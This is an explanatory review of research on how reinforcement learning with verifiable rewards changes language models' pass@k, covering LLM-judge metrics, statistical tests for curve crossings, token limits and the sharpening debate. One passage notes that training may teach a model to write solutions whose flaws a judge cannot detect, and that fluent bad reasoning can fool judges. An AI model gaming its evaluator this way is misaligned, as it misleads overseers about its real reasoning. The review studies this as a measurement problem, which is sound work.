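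CoT-Pass@k is meant to catch solutions that use a wrong method but happen to reach the right answer, and none of the four edits imitates this. Sun and colleagues (2026), cited by Taşaltı and colleagues, ran a closer test using solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning. Leading judge models passed up to half of them as flawless.

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much CoT-Pass@k differs from pass@k. They compared four Qwen2.5 models with six newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, using Qwen3.6 as the judge and averaging over four sets of competition problems.

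| | Qwen2.5 models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between pass@1 and CoT-Pass@1 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Right answers with approved reasoning | 61.6% | 94.8% |

The gap at k = 64 shrank partly because the judge rejected far fewer of the newer models' solutions. The newer models also had many more right answers per problem, and a model keeps credit for a problem as long as the judge approves one of them. The Qwen2.5 models typically had eight or fewer right answers among 64 samples on the problems they solved, and the judge rejected them all in 80 of 116 such cases. The newer models typically had 33 or more, and the judge rejected them all in only 1 of 287 cases.

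Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole change. On the Turkish olympiad, two Qwen2.5 models and one newer model had the same pass@64, 59.4%, but the judge lowered that score by 43.8 and 46.9 points for the Qwen2.5 models and by 18.8 for the newer one. The newer models in this comparison have at most 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### What remains of the defence

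The original result still has some value despite the test with deliberate errors. In CoT-Pass@k, the judge receives only responses with right answers, so a judge that considered only the final answer would approve almost all of them. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of the right answers from the Qwen2.5 models, so something in the reasoning must have affected its verdicts.

Qwen3.6 approved 23% of a Qwen2.5 model's right answers when only one or two of 64 samples were right, and 74% when 33 or more were. Lucky answers would produce this pattern, because they make up a larger share of right answers when right answers are rare. Wen and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model too, and they agreed with the rejections they read. So they are probably right that many of the base model's rare AIME successes were lucky. This doesn't contradict the manual checks by Yue and colleagues, who asked only whether a problem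 had at least one sound solution.

The judge's approvals deserve less trust, and the claim that RLVR improved reasoning depends on them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught the model to write solutions in which the judge can't find a mistake. If so, some of the trained model's lead on CoT-Pass@k may come from neater writing.

They also offer evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. They trained the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of RLVR and tested it on AIME. Solutions from later stages produced better models, and a model trained on the final model's solutions nearly matched its pass@1. These results generally held even for solutions the judge had marked as wrong, so the judge's verdict was a poor guide to which solutions were useful for training.

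The small gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k for newer models has two possible explanations. These models may reach their right answers through sound reasoning, which would make ordinary pass@k less misleading than it used to be. Or their bad reasoning may be too fluent for the judges to catch. CoT-Pass@k can't distinguish between these explanations when its judges fail to notice a changed number.

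Token limits can also distort the scores. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 84% to 90% of the samples from two Qwen3.5 models on the English AIME problems were cut off before they finished. Quadrupling the limit raised pass@64 from 40% to 96.7%. A model that gets no correct answer in 64 attempts may therefore only have had too few tokens. Token limits affect judge models too. When Gemma 4 judged newer models that reasoned at length, the measured gap was 5.7 points, and up to 93% of it came from judgments that hit the limit.

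Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge should first publish how it responds to deliberate errors in solutions with correct answers. They also want evaluators to report any judged score alongside ordinary pass@k, at more than one token limit. The entire test with deliberate errors took about a sixth as many judge tokens as Qwen3.6 used in the comparison of older and newer models.

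## Do models trained by reinforcement learning fall behind their base models at large k?

Some models do fall behind, but in the most careful measurements the net loss is about 2% of problems or less, and a plot of two pass@k curves isn't enough to establish a loss. Yue and colleagues made the claim prominent when they compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

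### The original comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. SimpleRL-Zoo, an open research project, had trained a version of each with RLVR on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The six test benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024.

All models sampled at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens and a *top-p* of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The prompts contained no worked examples. Such examples usually help a base model answer in the right format, but they might also have influenced its reasoning. Most of the larger benchmarks used 128 samples per problem, and AIME 2024 and AMC23 used 1,024.

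The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two models from other projects, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, also fell behind their base models on AIME 2024 as k grew, after starting nearly 30 points ahead. The programming and image benchmarks showed the same pattern. Earlier work had reported similar declines, but only for single models on one or two benchmarks.

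The results were less uniform when Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six reinforcement learning algorithms and 2,000 competition problems. At k = 256, all six trained versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On 821 held-out problems from the same source as the training problems, three were slightly ahead and three were behind. A clearer loss appeared when they continued training with one of the algorithms, GRPO:

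| Training steps | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and reduced the number of held-out problems solved at k = 256 by about 7, out of 821. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 more points and reduced the number solved at k = 256 by another 36.

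### Why two lines that cross don't prove a crossing

Yang studies the difference between the two curves, measured on the same problems:

$$D(k)=\text{pass@}k^{\text{trained}}-\text{pass@}k^{\text{base}}$$

The trained model is ahead where D(k) is positive and behind where it is negative.

Suppose a trained model is truly better than its base model at k = 1 and exactly as good at k = 128. Noise will make the measured difference at k = 128 negative about half the time, and the plotted lines will then cross even though the true difference is never negative. Because neighbouring values of k share the same samples, a single chance error can look like a steady loss over a long range of k.

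Separate error bars at each k don't solve this, because someone who searches 128 points for one reliably below zero has many chances of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of points. That is too strict here because neighbouring points are nearly identical. In one of Yang's simulations, the Bonferroni correction detected a real loss 11% of the time, while a method that accounted for this similarity detected it 22% of the time.

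A crossing requires the RL-trained model to score reliably higher than its base model at one k and reliably lower at a larger k. If the trained model is worse at every k, there is no crossing.

The loss is easiest to understand when k equals n, the number of samples per problem. Each model has then either solved a problem or not, and the measured difference over m problems is

$$\hat D(n)=\frac{\text{gained}-\text{lost}}{m}$$

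where "gained" counts the problems that only the trained model solved and "lost" counts those that only the base model solved. In the AIME 2024 lists by Yue and colleagues, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the base model's 23 problems and no others, so it lost four and gained none. If the two models were equally good, each of those four problems would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would go against the trained one 1 time in 16. Even with 1,024 samples per problem, a benchmark of 30 problems can't establish a loss of this size.

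### A test for the whole curve

Yang's test first calculates the difference in estimated pass@k on each problem at every k, then averages over problems to get the measured curve. To estimate how much this curve could vary by chance, the test draws one random number for each problem and multiplies that problem's deviation from the average by it. Using the same number at every k preserves the correlation between neighbouring points. Averaging the products over problems gives one simulated error curve, and the test generates 4,000 of them.

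The simulated errors determine the width of a band around the measured curve. In 95% of evaluations, such a band should contain the entire true curve. Yang accepts a crossing only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. The band also gives a range for the k at which the trained model first falls behind. If the whole band is above zero up to k = 10 and first falls below zero at k = 61, that k is between 11 and 61.

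A less demanding test checks only whether the trained model falls behind its base model at some k. Its p-value is roughly the probability of seeing evidence of a loss at least this strong if the trained model never really fell behind. A small p-value doesn't show that the two pass@k curves cross, since a trained model that was worse at every k would also get one.

### The public models, retested

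Yang applied both tests to nine public models at token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Half of the 1,000 test problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. Six of the nine models had pass@k curves that visibly crossed the base model's. The table shows five of these six models, with the number of problems gained minus the number lost at the largest k.

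| Trained model | Largest k | Lead at k = 1 | Lines cross at | Net problems at largest k | p-value for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 128 | 14.5 points | k = 25 | −25 | 0.017 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-14B | 128 | 14.3 points | k = 34 | −17 | 0.15 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-32B | 128 | 14.8 points | k = 34 | −21 | 0.050 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 256 | 8.3 points | k = 27 | −11 | 0.029 |
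| ProRL-1.5B | 256 | 14.1 points | k = 56 | −9 | 0.20 |

The sixth, SimpleRL-Zoo's Llama-3.1-8B, crossed at k = 74 with a p-value of 0.41. Only the 7B Qwen model met the criterion for a crossing, and it did so narrowly, as the top of its band was less than 0.1 percentage points below zero from k = 114 onwards.

Nine independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Yang therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are more tests. The results for the 7B Qwen model and DeepScaleR did not meet this stricter requirement, so none of the six visible crossings was statistically significant after the correction.

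The crossings may still be real. Yue and colleagues had already tested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that crossed, and all four fell behind their base models again when Yang retested them. However, half of Yang's problems came from MATH-500, which the original comparison had also included. The four results also aren't fully independent of each other, because the models were tested on the same 1,000 problems. A test with 1,000 problems also misses most losses this small. Yang estimates that it had a 21% chance of detecting ProRL's loss.

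DeepScaleR showed no loss when Yang retested it on 500 new problems with 64 samples each, but this is also weak evidence. In simulations, even a test of 1,000 problems with 64 samples each detected the loss only about 21% of the time.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the problems. At k = 128, SimpleRL-Zoo's 32B model trailed its base model by 2.1 points on Yang's problems and by about 9 on Minerva. The 9-point deficit is much harder to attribute to chance. On 250 problems, it could mean that the base model alone solved 30 and the trained model alone solved 7, a split that two equally good models would produce far less than once in a thousand comparisons.

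### How a token limit can hide or create a loss

A sample that reaches the token limit before giving an answer normally counts as wrong. This can lower base models' scores more, because they often write longer or more rambling answers than their trained versions. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base samples cut off | DeepScaleR samples cut off | Lead at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossing |
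|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | +0.5 points (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | visible at k = 27, but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | supported, starting between k = 9 and k = 33 |

DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 fell by more than half when the limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Much of its apparent advantage at the lower limit came from the base model's unfinished answers.

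Extra samples don't necessarily make up for a tight length limit. Suppose the correct solutions to a problem are long, and the limit lowers the base model's success rate from 3% to 1%. Its chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts falls from 86% to 47%. If no correct solution fits within the limit, more samples won't help. A limit that is too low for the base model can therefore hide a crossing between the two models' pass@k curves.

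A short token limit can also make trained models score below their base model. On 542 programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both had a higher pass@1 than their base model and no statistically supported loss at any k. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the base model reached the limit on 50% of its samples and the trained models on 61% to 82%. At that limit, both trained models did significantly worse than the base model at every k from 1 to 64.

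Raising the token limit doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model for two of the nine public models, failed to finish 78% of its answers at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000. Its pass@1 was 4.3% at both limits. Its trained versions were far ahead at every k tested, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because the base model usually kept writing until it hit the limit.

Token limits can't explain why the pass@k curves of SimpleRL-Zoo's three larger Qwen models cross those of their base models, because all of these models ran out of tokens on less than 2% of samples. The main obstacle there was therefore the number of problems.

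### Four models on new competition problems

Half of the problems behind DeepScaleR's result at 32,000 tokens came from its own training data, and neither half alone provided enough evidence for a crossing. Yang therefore collected 1,060 other competition problems, removed any that overlapped with that training data, and committed to a method of analysis before drawing samples. Two 1.5B models, two 7B models and their base models each produced 128 samples per problem at a limit of 32,768 tokens.

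| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Problems lost at k = 128 | Problems gained at k = 128 | Trained model first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | 33 | 12 | between k = 11 and k = 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | 33 | 11 | between k = 12 and k = 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 points | 14 | 22 | no supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | 22 | 21 | no supported loss |

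Both 1.5B models met the criterion for a crossing, and their p-values (below 0.003) stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. This is the best evidence that RLVR-trained models can fall behind their base models. The net loss was 21 problems for DeepScaleR and 22 for ProRL, or about 2%. Both trained models were still the better choice for anyone drawing ten samples or fewer.

ProRL's developers trained it for unusually long and argued that this expands the range of problems a model can solve. On these problems, however, it lost the ability to solve three times as many as it gained. But their strongest examples came from tasks that the base model did badly, and competition mathematics may not be such a task.

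The 1.5B base model still ran out of tokens on 7.8% of its samples, compared with 0.7% for DeepScaleR. Yang checked whether this could have produced the crossing by counting some of the base model's unfinished wrong answers as correct. The curves still crossed when any share up to 83% of those answers counted as correct. At higher shares, it was no longer certain that the base model trailed at k = 1, but it still led at large k.

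The results do not establish that either 7B model falls behind its base model at large k. AceReason was ahead of its base model at every k up to 128. Skywork solved one fewer problem than its base model at the largest k, but it also ran out of tokens more often (7.6% of samples against 2.8%), which should have lowered its score.

7B models may still fall behind their base models at large k. The four models differed in their training as well as their size, and SimpleRL-Zoo's 7B model had the strongest sign of a loss among the nine public models. A loss could also begin after k = 128. Stronger base models solve most problems within a few attempts, so any remaining difference would depend on a small number of very hard problems.

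### Sampling up to k = 4096

Public models differ in too many ways to show what a particular kind of training does. Yang therefore trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO, which draws a group of samples for each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Three of these had group sizes (G) of 4, 8 and 16, and the fourth had G = 4 and a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. Each had 100 training updates on a pool of 8,000 problems.

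The fifth version was trained with *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to reproduce given text. Here the text was the worked solutions that came with 1,405 of the problems in the pool.

On 1,000 problems with 256 samples per problem, all four GRPO models fell slightly behind their base models beyond about k = 128, but none of the gaps was statistically significant. The test had at most a 7% chance of detecting gaps that small. Yang then used 3,000 new problems and measured up to k = 4096, drawing the extra samples only for the hard problems.

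At k = 1, the GRPO model with G = 8 was 23 points ahead of the base model, and the fine-tuned model was 12 points ahead. The table lists the differences at larger k, converted into numbers of problems.

| Training | First falls behind at | Difference at k = 4096 | 95% band at k = 4096 | p-value for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 4 | k = 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 | 0.043 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | k = 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 | 0.008 |
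| GRPO, G = 16 | k = 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 | 0.045 |
| GRPO, G = 4, weaker penalty | k = 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 | 0.075 |
| Worked solutions | never | +24 | +7 to +41 | 1.00 |

All four GRPO models fell behind near k = 200 and stayed behind, but the evidence is much stronger for the model with G = 8 than for the others. It was the only one to meet the criterion for a crossing, with the loss beginning between k = 95 and k = 791. Its band includes zero at k = 4096, so the evidence supports a loss only at smaller values of k. The models with G = 4, G = 8 and G = 16 all passed the test for any loss, but only G = 8 still passes after a Holm correction across the four models' p-values.

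The agreement between the four is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four were compared with the same base model samples on the same problems. An unusually lucky batch of those samples would have put all four behind.

The fine-tuned model's lead is more certain, since its band was above zero at every k. But the comparison reflects a difference in information as well as in training method, because the fine-tuned model was trained on complete solutions, while the GRPO models received only feedback on whether their own answers were right.

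The GRPO models lost only 0.3% to 0.6% of the problems at k = 4096, while the G = 8 model had gained about 23 points at k = 1. The base model would be the better choice only for a user who had a reliable checker and could run hundreds of attempts per problem.

Longer training might produce larger losses, as it did in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. DeepScaleR and ProRL were trained for 17 to 30 times as many updates as these GRPO models, and they lost about 2% of problems on a different test set. The controlled runs also had a limit of 3,072 tokens. On the earlier set of 1,000 problems, the same base model ran out of tokens on about 13% of its samples at a similar limit, so a higher limit might have changed the results.

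### Results outside mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and the pattern may not hold for other tasks. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems in six areas, including logic puzzles and questions about tables, and repeated the comparison on two tasks.

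On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model's curve crossed its base model's at k = 64, while the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. Neither result is strong, because the benchmark has only 30 problems and the differences were not tested for significance. The second task was the Zebra Puzzle, in which the solver works out from a list of clues which attributes belong together. Both trained models stayed ahead of their base models at every k. The 7B model levelled off at around k = 32, and the 32B model was still improving at the largest k tested.

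Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen plenty of mathematics in their original training but few puzzles of this kind, so they had more to learn about the puzzles from RLVR. The difference in training mattered. Their 7B model averaged 39% on the puzzles, which were scored with partial credit, while three models that other teams had trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less.

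They also found that raising the temperature or top-p improved the trained model's pass@k at large k. Comparing the models at only one sampling setting can therefore exaggerate how far the trained model falls behind its base model, although Yue and colleagues found that a higher temperature narrowed the gap but did not close it.

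## Does a crossing show that training added no new ability?

A crossing shows only a net loss, which can hide gains. On the new competition problems that Yang collected, ProRL fell behind its base model at large k, yet it solved 11 problems that the base model had missed in 128 attempts. So when Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR gives a model no new reasoning ability, they relied on more than the curves. Their argument has three steps:

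1. With enough samples, the base model solves nearly every problem that the trained model solves.
2. The base model was already likely to write the solutions that the trained model writes.
3. Training therefore only makes existing solutions more frequent.

Researchers often call this conclusion *sharpening*.

### How well the premises hold

The lists of solved problems support the first premise, with exceptions. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved nothing that its base model had missed. For programming, Yue and colleagues list which of LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450 each model solved. Both models solved 19, the base model alone solved another four, and the trained model alone solved one. That one problem doesn't refute the premise, because the base model may have been unlucky. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt still fails 128 times in a row about 8% of the time.

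For the second premise, they used *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a response Y of T tokens to a problem x, it is

$$\text{PPL}(Y\mid x)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token t.

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 means it is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

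Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random. For each, they sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RLVR-trained version, then calculated the perplexity of all the responses under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to generate.

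Two problems are a very small sample, and a more basic weakness is that perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual token, to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. The solution's perplexity is only 0.7% higher than if that token were certain. Ten such tokens would raise it by 7%, but the base model would produce all ten only once in 10³⁰ samples. Low perplexity is therefore good evidence that a solution is written in the base model's usual style, but weak evidence that the base model could have found it.

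### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k. The curve of Oat-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with RLVR, did not. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RLVR stays within what the base model can already do.

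*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) reports a similar contrast on 675 olympiad problems, with 256 samples per problem. Compared with the same base results, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, gained 25 and lost 61.

Training on worked examples doesn't always help, though. In an experiment described below, search agents trained this way lost more solvable problems than they gained on questions where the second search depended on the first. The 200 scripted demonstrations used there probably contained much less to learn from than DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. The benefit may depend on how much useful information the training text contains, and RLVR provides only a judgment of whether each answer is correct.

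### What "already present" can mean

Wu and colleagues state the argument mathematically. They define a model's *support* as the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero, and they prove that RLVR can't add anything to this set. RLVR learns only from samples that the model produces, so it never rewards an answer whose probability is exactly zero. Therefore, as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't end up higher than the base model's.

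The theorem is correct but hardly constrains real models. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Every model's support therefore includes every possible text, even a proof nobody has thought of yet, so in that sense distillation can't add anything new either.

They therefore introduce a threshold, for example 10⁻⁴, and treat less probable answers as practically out of reach. With a threshold, training can add something. They prove an upper bound on how much probability one update can give to an answer below the threshold. The bound depends on the KL divergence δ, a standard measure of how far the model has already moved from its base model. But the bound is never lower than √(2δ), so even when δ is only 0.02, it allows a probability of 20% and doesn't rule out large gains.

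Any claim that an ability was "already present" before training needs to state the number of attempts allowed. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5, the model needed about a million attempts on average to solve it before training and needs about two afterward.

| Attempts | Chance that the base model solves it | Chance that the trained model solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50% |
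| 100 | 0.01% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

It is reasonable to call this sharpening. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLVR in which training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. If p is the old success rate, the new one is

$$p'=\frac{e^{\beta}p}{1-p+e^{\beta}p}$$

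where a larger β means that the reward counts for more relative to the penalty for moving away from the base model. With p = 10⁻⁶ and e^β equal to a million, p′ is 0.5. The correct answers keep the same proportions among themselves, and no answer appears that wasn't possible before.

Calling this a new ability is just as reasonable, because nobody who tried the base model a hundred or even ten thousand times would have said it could solve the problem.

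The formula also shows that this ideal kind of sharpening can't cause a crossing. Since p′ is never lower than p, pass@k can't fall on any problem at any k. A real crossing therefore means that training made correct answers rarer on some problems.

RLVR also seems unlikely to raise a success rate from 10⁻⁶ by training on that problem alone, because 10,000 samples would have only a 1% chance of including a correct answer to reward. Yue and colleagues similarly argue that RLVR should stay close to the base model, because the number of possible texts is enormous and a sample very different from what the base model tends to produce is usually nonsense and earns no reward. But each round of training samples from the current model, which changes from round to round. Training on easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one until correct answers start to appear, and RLVR can then reward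 them directly.

### What happens to single problems

Yang compared success rates on each problem before and after training, which can reveal changes that an average hides. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After the training that produced ProRL, the model solved the first problem in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the second. Chance can't explain the difference, since the successes on the first problem were split almost evenly between two halves of the sample (53 of 64 and 52 of 64).

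The average success rate on these two problems rose from 11% to 41%. But the base model had solved both within 128 attempts, while ProRL solved only one. If the same happens across many problems, pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls.

Yang derives that problems with the same starting success rate can diverge when their wrong answers are distributed differently. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on two problems. On the first, its errors are spread evenly over 90 different wrong answers, and on the second, they are all the same. Suppose training then favours the answers the model already gives most often, for example by squaring each answer's probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The success rate on the first problem rises to 53%, because the correct answer was the most common one, while on the second it falls to 1%. Rewards for correct answers counteract this fall,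 but they may not be enough when a wrong answer starts out much more likely than the correct one.

ProRL and DeepScaleR each lost 33 competition problems, about 3% of the total. In most of the other comparisons, the share was around 2%. Without the lost problems, neither trained model falls behind its base model at any k up to 128. This must be true at k = 128, because removing every lost problem leaves only gains. Yang also made a more informative comparison by removing the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, regardless of the trained model's results. The crossings remained.

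More than 99% of the failed answers ended normally with a final answer, so the token limit does not explain the failures, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had missed. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses on these problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained model could still solve. In about half the cases, this answer was the base model's most common wrong answer.

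ProRL could still solve some of these problems. In an earlier test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, it had 22 such problems. After 4,352 attempts at each, it had solved nine at least once and the other 13 never.

Yang then tested whether a better start would be enough for ProRL to solve the problems. The base model had produced a complete correct solution to nine of them. Yang gave ProRL the opening of each solution and sampled 32 continuations per problem for each opening length.

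| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | none |
| 512 | 0.7% |
| 2,048 | 2.3% |
| 4,096 | 17.2% |

Even with 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, no attempt reached the correct answer on more than half of the problems. On one olympiad problem, a trained model worked out the step that leads to the correct answer, 179/250, but then wrote that its first calculation was perhaps right after all. It gave the same wrong answer, 89/125, in 125 of 128 attempts. The trained model keeps returning to the wrong answer even after writing the key part of the right solution, so a bad first step is only part of the problem.

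Yang concludes that RLVR improves hard problems on average and that the loss comes from this small minority. The average improvement is well supported, but many hard problems did not improve. The base model solved 27 of the problems exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL never solved 12 of these, and DeepScaleR never solved 16. On the rest, the typical success rate was about seven times the base model's.

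Chance could also explain most of those complete failures. A model whose success rate stayed at exactly 1 in 128 would fail all of its next 128 attempts 37% of the time, or on about 10 of the 27 problems. ProRL failed on 12, only slightly more. The losses are more convincing on problems that the base model had solved several times, such as the AIME problem that went from 14 successes to none.

### Longer training and less familiar tasks

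ProRL provides the best-known evidence that RLVR can add abilities. In Wu and colleagues' summary, ProRL argues that earlier studies concentrated on fields such as mathematics, where the base model may already have had too much training. RLVR then stops improving the model early unless developers keep its outputs varied. ProRL reported that prolonged training greatly improved pass@k at large k on some tasks in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles on which the base model did badly.

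A base model may score low on such puzzles because it solves them but writes the answers in the wrong format. When Wu and colleagues repeated this comparison, they rewrote the program that reads the answers. In the palindrome task, for example, the base model often put spaces between the letters, as in "k h g a g h k". In another task, it wrote "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the required answer was only the factors. Learning the required format is useful, but it doesn't give the model a new way of reasoning.

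More training alone is not enough, either. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model over 300 steps of DAPO. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. Although this run was much shorter than ProRL's, its results worsened steadily.

There is little evidence on tasks where the base model scores zero at large k. Wu and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model with up to 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects. AceReason solved 28 problems that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 56 that the base model had solved. The base model may have been able to solve even those 28, since no success in 8,192 attempts is compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,700.

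An experiment with the Countdown number puzzle shows more clearly how an almost absent skill can develop. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) replaced the numbers in each solution with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 becomes the pattern A/B + C, and trained small Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. In one run, they removed every puzzle built on A/B + C, including its four-number extensions such as A/(B+C) + D.

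The untrained models could write expressions of these forms, but very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed one, even with 512 times the training budget. After RLVR on the other patterns, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing ones. The simple pattern appeared before the longer ones. Models trained on three and four numbers also improved on five, where the smallest model reached a pass@32 of 68%.

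Park and colleagues attribute this to recombining smaller skills that the models had practised. The base model already produced every pattern, as a defender of sharpening can point out, but it almost never selected the right ones for a problem, and selecting the right method is a large part of being able to solve a problem.

The cross-domain study by Cheng and colleagues found no crossing on Zebra puzzles, or on AIME 2024 for its 32B model. In a separate experiment, they trained a different model on each of six areas, using 3,000 problems per area, and tested every model on all six. This helps distinguish learning from drawing out what a model already knows. If training on logic puzzles improves a model's mathematics, the training is probably drawing out mathematics the model already knew.

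Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training in other areas. Scores on logic puzzles, on predicting what a program will do, and on questions about tables rose mainly after training on the same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues infer that RLVR draws out existing knowledge in the first three areas and is more likely to teach new skills in the others. This explanation also fits work they cite in which random or incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores.

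However, most of the transfer in mathematics and programming was to the easier benchmarks, with much less to AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. So the hard problems that matter most at large k may also need training of their own, even in a familiar subject.

### Agents that can search

Repeated attempts may be a poor substitute for working in several steps. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, a thousand attempts won't help much unless it can recall one of the facts without searching.

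In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR and another to imitate worked demonstrations, using the same 200 questions and a search tool for both. They then drew 64 samples per problem at each value of T, up to five rounds.

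| Test (100 problems each) | Base model | RLVR | Demonstrations | Gained and lost by RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 and 1 |

On the last kind of question, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from usual. The RLVR model was slightly behind at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%) and moved ahead at around k = 4. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR taught the agent to solve problems that the base model could not solve with any number of samples.

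The experiment can't show that much. When two equally good models differ on six problems, the split will be five to one or more uneven about 22% of the time. A model that fails 64 times in a row on a problem could still have a success rate as high as 4.6%. The RLVR model's advantage over the model trained on demonstrations is better supported, because nine of the dependent questions were solved only by the RLVR model and one only by the other.

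Zhai and colleagues' analysis of how the agent changed also sounds much like sharpening. The trained agent got better at turning retrieved text into an answer. It didn't learn to use longer chains of searches, since neither it nor the base model improved noticeably after two rounds. Zhai and colleagues say that training shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, without adding many new ones. They call the result an expansion of ability, while Yue and colleagues would call it a more efficient use of existing ability.

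### Which tasks gain and which lose

Whether training adds new ability seems to depend mostly on the base model's familiarity with the task. The losses at large k are clearest in competition mathematics, where the base model can already solve most problems given enough attempts, so training can add few solvable problems and could lose many. On Zebra puzzles and the held-out Countdown patterns, the base model rarely succeeded, so training had much more to add.

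An unfamiliar task does not guarantee a gain, because training also has to include the right kind of task. The search agents had no mathematics in their RLVR training and showed no net change in mathematics. AceReason's developers trained it on mathematics and programming, and it lost 23 problems and gained 10 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

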